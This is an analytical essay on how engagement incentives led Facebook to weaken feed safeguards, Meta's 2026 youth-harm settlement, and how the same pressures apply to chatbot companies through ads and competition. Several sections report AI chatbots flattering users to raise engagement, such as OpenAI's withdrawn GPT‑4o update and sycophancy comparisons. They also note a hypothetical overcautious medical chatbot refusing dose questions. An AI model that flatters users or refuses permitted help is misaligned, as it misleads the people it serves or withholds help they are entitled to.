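Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note that lists Facebook's weights for interactions with posts in the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a comment of more than a few words 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other. The multiplier for strangers was 0.3, so a paragraph of abuse from a stranger could still earn a post 9 points.

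In an example with invented probabilities, Facebook is choosing whether to show a friend's holiday photo or an article about immigration first. It predicts a 20 per cent chance that the user will like the photo, a 2 per cent chance of a "love" reaction and a 1 per cent chance of a long comment. For the article, it predicts a 5 per cent chance of a like, 8 per cent of an "angry" reaction and the same 1 per cent of a long comment. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60, and the article scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.75. The article appears first, although the user is more likely to respond to the photo.

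Facebook could also demote a post it considered harmful, for example by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, as Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021). This oversight made demotion least effective against the highest-scoring posts. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores.

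### "Meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer original posts. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal company documents, which showed that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook if the decline continued.

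Staff settled on the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the change mostly increased the number of people who used it each day.

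The same change seems to have made content on the site angrier. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. That November, a research memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80 per cent of its output because of the new ranking. Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, though they did not share the parties' and publishers' interest in blaming the company for what they chose to post.

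In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, Facebook defended the change as the result of research on well-being. It argued that political polarization in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarization, but not to the company's own researchers' narrower finding that the ranking rewarded outrage.

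Facebook had evidence that the change might benefit users when it launched it, so the launch did not put engagement ahead of safety. Facebook's decisions after staff reported harm are a better test of whether it made that choice.

### Five points for anger

Staff had doubts about emoji reactions early on. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weights in stages. The table shows each set of weights applied to the two invented posts, with the weight on comments kept at 30.

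| Period | Weight on "love" | Weight on "angry" | Photo's score | Article's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content. Users' activity on the site did not change.

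Reason (2021) objected that critics had ignored the "love" reaction, which carried the same weight as "angry" and which people used about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million). This fairly answers the claim that Facebook valued anger above affection, but it doesn't address posts like the article in the example, which attract anger and no love.

Facebook could have made this change sooner. In 2019 staff proposed cutting the weights on several reactions, but the company cancelled the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later said the company was wary of treating one emotion differently from another, which isn't an engagement motive. Facebook kept a harmful setting for another year and gained no extra activity from it. Concern for its reputation seems to have influenced the final weight. According to the 2020 proposal, staff asked the communications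 department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

### Posts rated "bad for the world"

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with very large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers then trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to demote posts that users were likely to rate bad, as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). The test reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said the decrease had prompted the team to try something else.

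In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable content than in the first test, but visits and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a technology company overriding a safeguard to protect engagement. Facebook had a safeguard that worked, weakened it, and recorded a fall in visits as the reason. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that Facebook never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Even if that is true, usage could still have been the deciding factor. In Facebook's favour, the team kept looking until it found a version it could launch, which was better for users than nothing. Roose and colleagues do not say how large the fall in visits was, so it is unclear how much engagement Facebook was unwilling to give up.

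### Long chains of reshares

People can reshare a post until most of those seeing it have no connection with its author. Facebook's ranking encouraged this through a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further down the chain were likely to share or comment on it. Integrity staff found that reducing this term for posts about politics and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

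Staff then wanted to extend the change to all posts, partly because the program that identified political posts missed many of them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook document, describes a planned month-long test in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three groups, together 3 per cent of users, would each get a different limit on reshares, and another 1 per cent would be the control group. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, but also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

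In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the wider change to Zuckerberg. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Stepanov's memo identifies who made the decision, the safeguard and the measure that would rule it out. No published document identifies all three for Meta's later decisions about its AI characters. MSI was supposed to measure valuable contact between people, but by 2020 staff had spent two years reporting that it also rewarded outrage. Zuckerberg could therefore make only a weak case that protecting MSI protected users. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any such system to some extent, and that the integrity team existed to limit this.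 In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

Engagement does not explain every refusal. TIME describes a proposal to act against pages that built an audience by reposting other people's viral content. These pages produced nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from pages, but less than a fifth of page views. Staff expected no loss of visits or likes, yet Zuckerberg appeared to discourage further work. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook's policy executives also blocked a plan to notify people who had seen false news, because they feared the notices would go mostly to readers of right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied this and said the tool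 had not worked as well as hoped.

### The election measures

Days after the November 2020 US presidential election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers. Posts from CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and posts from highly partisan pages on the left and right became less visible. Some employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

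Facebook had prepared several such emergency measures, which it called "break glass" measures, and brought some back after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One capped the weight on live video at 60 times the basic value. The weight had previously gone as high as 600 times, because Facebook wanted more people to broadcast live.

In its 2021 memo, the company compared these measures to closing all the roads in a town because of a possible threat in one neighbourhood. The limits on live video had affected many broadcasts unrelated to the election. Facebook said it lifted the measures only when conditions became more normal, kept some until February, and permanently stopped recommending political groups. No published document shows that it lifted the measures to recover lost usage. On the available evidence, Facebook could defend this trade-off, although it should have tested the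 permanent version that employees asked about.

### When a safeguard pays for itself later

Some of Facebook's experiments suggest that it overestimated how much safeguards reduce engagement. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of tests whose later results were the opposite of their early ones.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
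| Facebook sends only the notifications most relevant to each user | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a test group | Users see about 0.4% more posts after a month | Users are less active overall after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time is higher than in the comparison group after three months |

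These results favour the commercial argument for safety. In the earlier formula, F is the revenue a company gives up by adopting a safeguard. Here, F looked positive in a short test but was probably negative in the long run, meaning that the safeguard probably increased revenue.

Such reversals are rare, however. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought published research exaggerated how often reversals happen, because reversals make interesting papers. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95 per cent of them, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision. But the experts said reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality, and many safeguards are changes of that kind. Most tests last between three days and three months, so a company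 will often stop before a reversal appears. Visits fell when Facebook demoted posts that were bad for the world, but that fall might also have disappeared after a year.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, so some harmful content earns money, at least in the short run.

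Engagement is not a perfect guide to revenue either, so a manager who protected engagement to protect revenue could have chosen the wrong metric. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), engagement fell sharply and people hid 50 per cent more posts, but Facebook made more money from them as they scrolled.

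### What Meta later had to pay

Meta's largest legal costs came from lawsuits over features that families and states said made young people use Instagram and Facebook compulsively, rather than over angry politics in the News Feed. The plaintiffs made progress by challenging the products' design, because US law broadly protects platforms from liability for what users post.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that more than a decade of heavy use of sites including Instagram and YouTube had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. The same month, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty in a case about Meta's failure to protect children from online predators, according to Claims Journal. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce harm to young people in the state, and compared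 the company to a polluting factory.

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all the remaining states without admitting wrongdoing. The main agreement covered 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal, and New Mexico and Florida did not join. The judge approved the main settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

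Several terms become stricter and the payment increases if Meta's rivals accept similar terms. The table is based on Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Term for users under 18 | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit across Facebook and Instagram | 2 hours | 1 hour |
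| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payment over ten years, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block, and neither applies to private messages. The final $5.3 billion is released only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and together pay a matching amount. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The condition also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty and found no precedent for it. A month later TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's.

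An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the public will see summaries of the findings.

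The settlement leaves the engagement-based feed in place. Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta does not personalise, but EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) criticises the decision not to make it the default. Such a feed would probably reduce use. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook, so it would not serve every safety goal.

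If Meta pays the full $18 billion, it will pay about $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that, by Meta's own calculation, losing the trial could have brought penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. A court would probably never have imposed that sum, about seven years' revenue, but even a 2 per cent chance of it would have an expected cost of $28 billion, so Meta had good reason to settle. Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares closed about 1 per cent higher that day.

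Whether the payment will deter other companies depends on how much Meta earned from the features the states objected to, which neither side has published. Meta may also have to make further payments, since more than 3,000 claims by individuals and families and about 1,300 by school districts were outstanding against it and other platforms when it settled.

Misleading the public has so far been more expensive for Meta than the designs themselves. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a separate case over deceptive statements about Facebook users' privacy (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The judgment also covers statements about misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). Meta expects to win on appeal.

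### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Chatbot companies face much the same decision as Facebook did with posts that were bad for the world. Sigerson and colleagues note that the long-run effects of changes to a chatbot's model or system prompt may be similarly hard to predict from short tests. But the two businesses differ in ways that change the incentive.

Facebook ranks what other people write, whereas a chatbot company trains the model that does the writing. Publishers and political parties needed time to learn that anger worked, and some disliked using it. Training a chatbot on users' ratings meets no such reluctance, and the chatbot can flatter each person differently. Training the model makes engagement easier to pursue, but it also gives the company more control when it wants to stop. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT‑4o update within days, while Facebook could reduce the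 reach of angry posts but couldn't rewrite them.

The privacy of chatbot conversations strengthens the engagement incentive. Thousands of people see the same viral post, so journalists can report on it and Facebook can ask a sample of viewers what they thought. But a chatbot conversation usually has only one reader. Instagram's effects on teenagers were also mostly private, and five years passed between the first newspaper reports on Meta's internal research in 2021 and the settlement with the states.

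Advertising supplied nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, so each extra minute of scrolling was a chance to show another advertisement. A company that charges a flat subscription fee has less incentive to increase time spent and more incentive to keep subscribers.

The cost of running a chatbot further weakens the incentive to maximize engagement. Showing one more post costs Facebook very little, whereas Character.AI lost money on the kind of long sessions that would have been very profitable for a social network. This cost will discourage companies less if computing becomes cheaper.

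Chatbot companies probably have less legal protection, which also weakens the incentive. Meta tried to have the states' claims dismissed under Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects platforms from claims over users' posts. That defence fits chatbots poorly because their answers come from the company's own model, although courts have not settled the question. The states now suing OpenAI have adopted the approach that worked against Meta.

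A bill the size of Meta's, $1.8 billion a year, would hurt a chatbot company more. It would equal about 3.6 per cent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026, four times its share of Meta's revenue, and OpenAI is still losing money.

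## Ads, competition and the power to stop a launch

Facebook could earn money from almost every extra minute people spent scrolling. OpenAI began to do something similar on 9 February 2026, when it started testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. Altman had once described combining ads with AI as "sort of uniquely unsettling", in a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

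### What an extra answer earns

Advertisers can pay OpenAI each time an ad appears or each time someone clicks on it, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If they pay per click, the expected profit from one more answer is

profit = a × k × b − c

where a is the chance that the answer carries an ad, k is the chance that the user clicks on it, b is the price of a click and c is the cost of computing the answer. The table uses invented numbers, with clicks at $2 and computing at one cent an answer.

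| Who gets the extra answer | Chance of an ad | Chance of a click | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber without ads | 0 | – | 0 | −1.0 cent |
| A free user planning a holiday | 50% | 2% | 2.0 cents | +1.0 cent |
| A free user chatting about a film | 20% | 1% | 0.4 cents | −0.6 cents |
| A free user talking about grief | 0 | – | 0 | −1.0 cent |

The last row is zero because OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and mental health. It also shows no ads to users it believes are under 18. OpenAI's *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. OpenAI should therefore earn little or nothing directly from the conversations where flattery and attachment can do the most harm.

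Personal conversations can still earn OpenAI money indirectly. Someone who confides in ChatGPT at night may open it the next morning to choose a mattress, and OpenAI can use past chats to pick the ad. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI more reason to encourage frequent visits than long conversations. It can also make free users profitable without them paying, whereas without ads they cost the company money until they subscribe.

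So far the incentive is small. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even $3 billion is less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe. OpenAI could earn as much by persuading about one in 90 of them to subscribe to Plus. But the incentive could grow, since the annual rate was only $1 billion at the end of August and cheaper computing would make more kinds of conversation profitable.

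### OpenAI's promises and the case against them

OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), three weeks before the test. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that people could always pay to avoid ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

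A company could keep that last promise about time spent and still try to increase the number of people who come back each day, which is the incentive that matters most here. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policies at OpenAI, made this point when she resigned on the day the test began. Her New York Times essay, republished in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, cites reports that the company was already optimising for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. She expected the first ads to follow the principles but worried about later ones, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

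Hitzig's essay is mainly a forecast. What she wrote about daily users came from published reports, not from anything she had seen herself. OpenAI offered some early evidence on the other side in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It reported in March that ads had not affected its "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Such measures can show whether ads annoy people, but not whether the company has begun to train its models differently.

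The best argument for ads is that they pay for free access. When Anthropic mocked OpenAI's ad plans in Super Bowl commercials, Altman replied that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people" and that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States (PPC Land, *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*). Hitzig accepted that free access was valuable but proposed funding it with a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour, much as American phone companies pay into a fund for rural service.

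Anthropic illustrated its objection to ads with the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, whereas one with ads would have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. But Anthropic conceded that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems. It did not rule out changing its mind, and promised only to be open about its reasons. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says that a service funded by its users has an incentive to satisfy them just enough to keep them paying, so even without ads, what earns revenue can differ from what benefits users.

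### Whether business customers make models more candid

Anthropic's IPO filing contains no plan to sell ads (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the first half of 2026, metered use brought in about 80 per cent of revenue and subscriptions the other 20 per cent. Subscriptions include team and company plans, so individuals supplied less than a fifth of revenue, according to Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026).

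The filing doesn't include the number of daily or monthly users. Anthropic also excludes individual subscribers from its main retention figure, arguing that a fixed price can't reflect customers spending more or less. It counts the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing, and acknowledges that it offers free access largely to build awareness and habits of use. Anthropic therefore has an interest in consumer habits, though mainly as a route to business sales. The filing's list of risks runs to about 94 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) leads with catastrophic misbehaviour by AI, the dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of the company's chief executive. These are much larger risks to an investor than lonely subscribers becoming attached to Claude.

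Yu and Rau's comparison of ten models gives mixed support to the idea that revenue from businesses makes models less sycophantic. If it does, Anthropic's models should have low sycophancy scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, but Claude Opus 4.7, from the same company with the same customers, was in a higher-scoring group alongside OpenAI's GPT‑5.4.

OpenAI's history also fits the theory poorly. Its sycophancy score fell by almost two-thirds between GPT‑4o and GPT‑5, which was released in August 2025, when consumer subscriptions still supplied at least 70 per cent of the company's revenue. OpenAI's shift towards business customers came later, so it can't explain most of that fall. Public embarrassment and a new test probably explain it better.

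Even a strong correlation between companies' revenue sources and their models' candor would not show that revenue sources affect candor. Founders who worry about safety may both avoid advertising and train more candid models. A candid model may also attract business customers, in which case its candor would explain the revenue. And there are only a handful of large developers, so testing fifty models doesn't provide fifty independent cases.

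A researcher could test directly whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers by sending the same personal questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers flatter the user. A difference would be damaging for OpenAI. Finding no difference would be less informative, because advertising could lead OpenAI to train a more flattering model for everyone, including users who don't see ads.

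### Code Orange, code red and the missed targets

OpenAI's internal alerts rise from yellow to orange to red. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees and described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". In the same message, he said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to the goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

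On 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reports that Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability, and to widen the range of questions it could handle. To free people for this work, he postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said businesses commonly use such alerts to force themselves to focus (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*, 2025).

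According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI fell short of several monthly sales targets in early 2026. The company was also struggling with subscriber cancellations.

Much of this competition was over what the products could do. Google had a stronger model and a popular image generator, and Anthropic was winning customers for coding. Faster and more reliable answers benefit users, and the code red delayed the ads that Hitzig later objected to. The Code Orange message is more troubling because it described a safer model as part of a growth problem. It shows a motive for overriding safeguards, but it doesn't identify one that OpenAI then removed.

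### Why each company may drop a safeguard that both would keep

Suppose companies A and B each earn $100 million a year from chatbots with the same safeguard against flattery. A company that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it takes $30 million of business from the rival, but dropping it also brings an expected $20 million in legal costs and reputational damage. If both drop it, both bear that cost and neither gains customers. The first column of results shows A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars.

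| Choice | If flattery wins customers | If half of that gain is lost to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Only A drops it | 110, 70 | 95, 85 |
| Only B drops it | 70, 110 | 85, 95 |
| Both drop it | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. If B keeps it, A earns 110 instead of 100, and if B drops it, A earns 80 instead of 70. B is in the same position, so both drop it and earn 80 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept it.

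In the earlier formula, competition raises F, the revenue a company gives up by adopting a safeguard, because the lost customers go to a rival. In the second case, flattery attracts the same customers, but enough others leave for the more candid chatbot to halve the gain to $15 million. That is less than the $20 million cost, so each company keeps the safeguard whatever the other does. This can happen even if users don't prefer candour on balance, as long as their distrust makes flattery unprofitable.

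Competition can discourage flattery only if people notice it and are willing to switch. Business customers come closest to meeting both conditions, since they can test a model's work before they sign a contract, and a reputation for safety has helped Anthropic win them. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a divorce has no similar way to test its answers, and switching is hard once the chatbot remembers two years of conversations.

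Companies also make this choice more than once. If B drops its safeguard a year after A does, A gains $10 million in the first year and then loses $20 million in every later year. A company that looks two years ahead would keep its safeguard, provided its rival could detect its removal. The rival would have to run its own tests, because developers don't all publish comparable sycophancy scores. Outside rules can also change the payoffs, by fining both companies equally or, as in Meta's settlement, by tying payments to what rivals accept.

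Anthropic has taken a conditional position of this kind on slowing the development of its most powerful models. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but considers most other measures useless unless the whole industry adopts them. Even so, EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. The delay concerned the dangers of powerful AI in general, not flattery, but it shows that a company facing strong competition can still act before its rivals do, at least when it loses only weeks.

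### A veto and a warning

A safety team that can only advise has to persuade a manager that an uncertain harm outweighs a gain the manager can see on a chart. If the team can block a launch, the manager has to fix the problem or persuade the team. OpenAI's testers could not block the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

People who can veto a launch will be blamed if a model hurts someone but get little credit if it helps a million others, so they may block too much. For example, a team that judged a medical chatbot only by its worst answer might have it refuse every question about doses. A veto also does little if managers can replace whoever uses it or decide which risks the team may consider.

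Advice sometimes succeeds. When OpenAI debated Replika's use of its model in 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and argued that letting the app use it was risky. In 2021, after the two companies stopped working together, OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

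Altman announced the end of that ban in October 2025. OpenAI then said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, so the council could first comment only after Altman had promised the product. The council unanimously opposed the plan, but staff and investors also objected before OpenAI shelved it, so it is impossible to say whether the council's opposition alone would have stopped the launch.

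Character.AI and Meta both accepted lower usage when they restricted minors' access to their AI characters, but each was facing lawsuits at the time. By contrast, Meta's AI leaders had earlier refused the parental controls that staff wanted, and former xAI employees say their company relaxed limits on sexual material while trying to increase active use. None of these accounts describes a safety team using a formal veto, but successful vetoes would be hard to find because companies rarely publicise products they decided not to release.

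### What makes a promise credible

A promise to put safety first is easier to believe if the company sets the threshold for stopping a launch in advance, names the person who decides, publishes the result and lets an outsider check it. In May 2025, OpenAI publicly pledged to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. But it didn't specify what score would block a launch or who would decide, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken the pledge.

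Suppose a threshold barred any model from launching after a statistically significant fall in its score on a test of emotional reliance or self-harm. Of two later OpenAI releases, it would have blocked GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose self-harm score fell significantly, but not GPT‑5.5 Instant, whose fall on emotional reliance was not significant.

A company could get around that rule by testing less, because small tests rarely produce statistically significant results. An alternative is the non-inferiority test used in drug trials. The company would have to run enough conversations to show that the new model is no more than, say, one point worse than the old one, so too small a test would count against the launch.

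A fixed threshold can also stop a release that would have helped people. GPT‑5.6 may have been such a release, because it gave better health advice. A sensible rule would therefore allow exceptions if a named executive approved each one and published the reasons. An executive who might have to defend the decision in court would probably read the test results closely.

Outside audits matter most for promises that nobody can check by using the product. CIPPIC calls OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers "a marketing pitch, not an obligation". That goes a little too far, because American states can sue a company for misleading consumers. But they would need evidence from inside the company. An auditor could examine the reward signals used in training and the records of launch decisions to see whether anyone had approved a change because it increased visits. *OpenAI's New Business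 Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators require such audits of advertising systems. It also proposes keeping the staff who optimise ads separate from those who align the model.

Hitzig wanted a board of independent experts and users' representatives whose decisions would bind OpenAI. The board would have authority mainly over the use of personal data and what the company tells its users. It could stop OpenAI from using a conversation about loneliness to target ads, but not from releasing a model that encouraged such conversations.

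Anthropic has gone further than most companies in building safety into its ownership structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that, together with employees, they can overrule the trust. Electing directors is also very different from deciding whether a new version of Claude is too flattering to release, which would still depend on its testers and on whether their managers have to listen to them.
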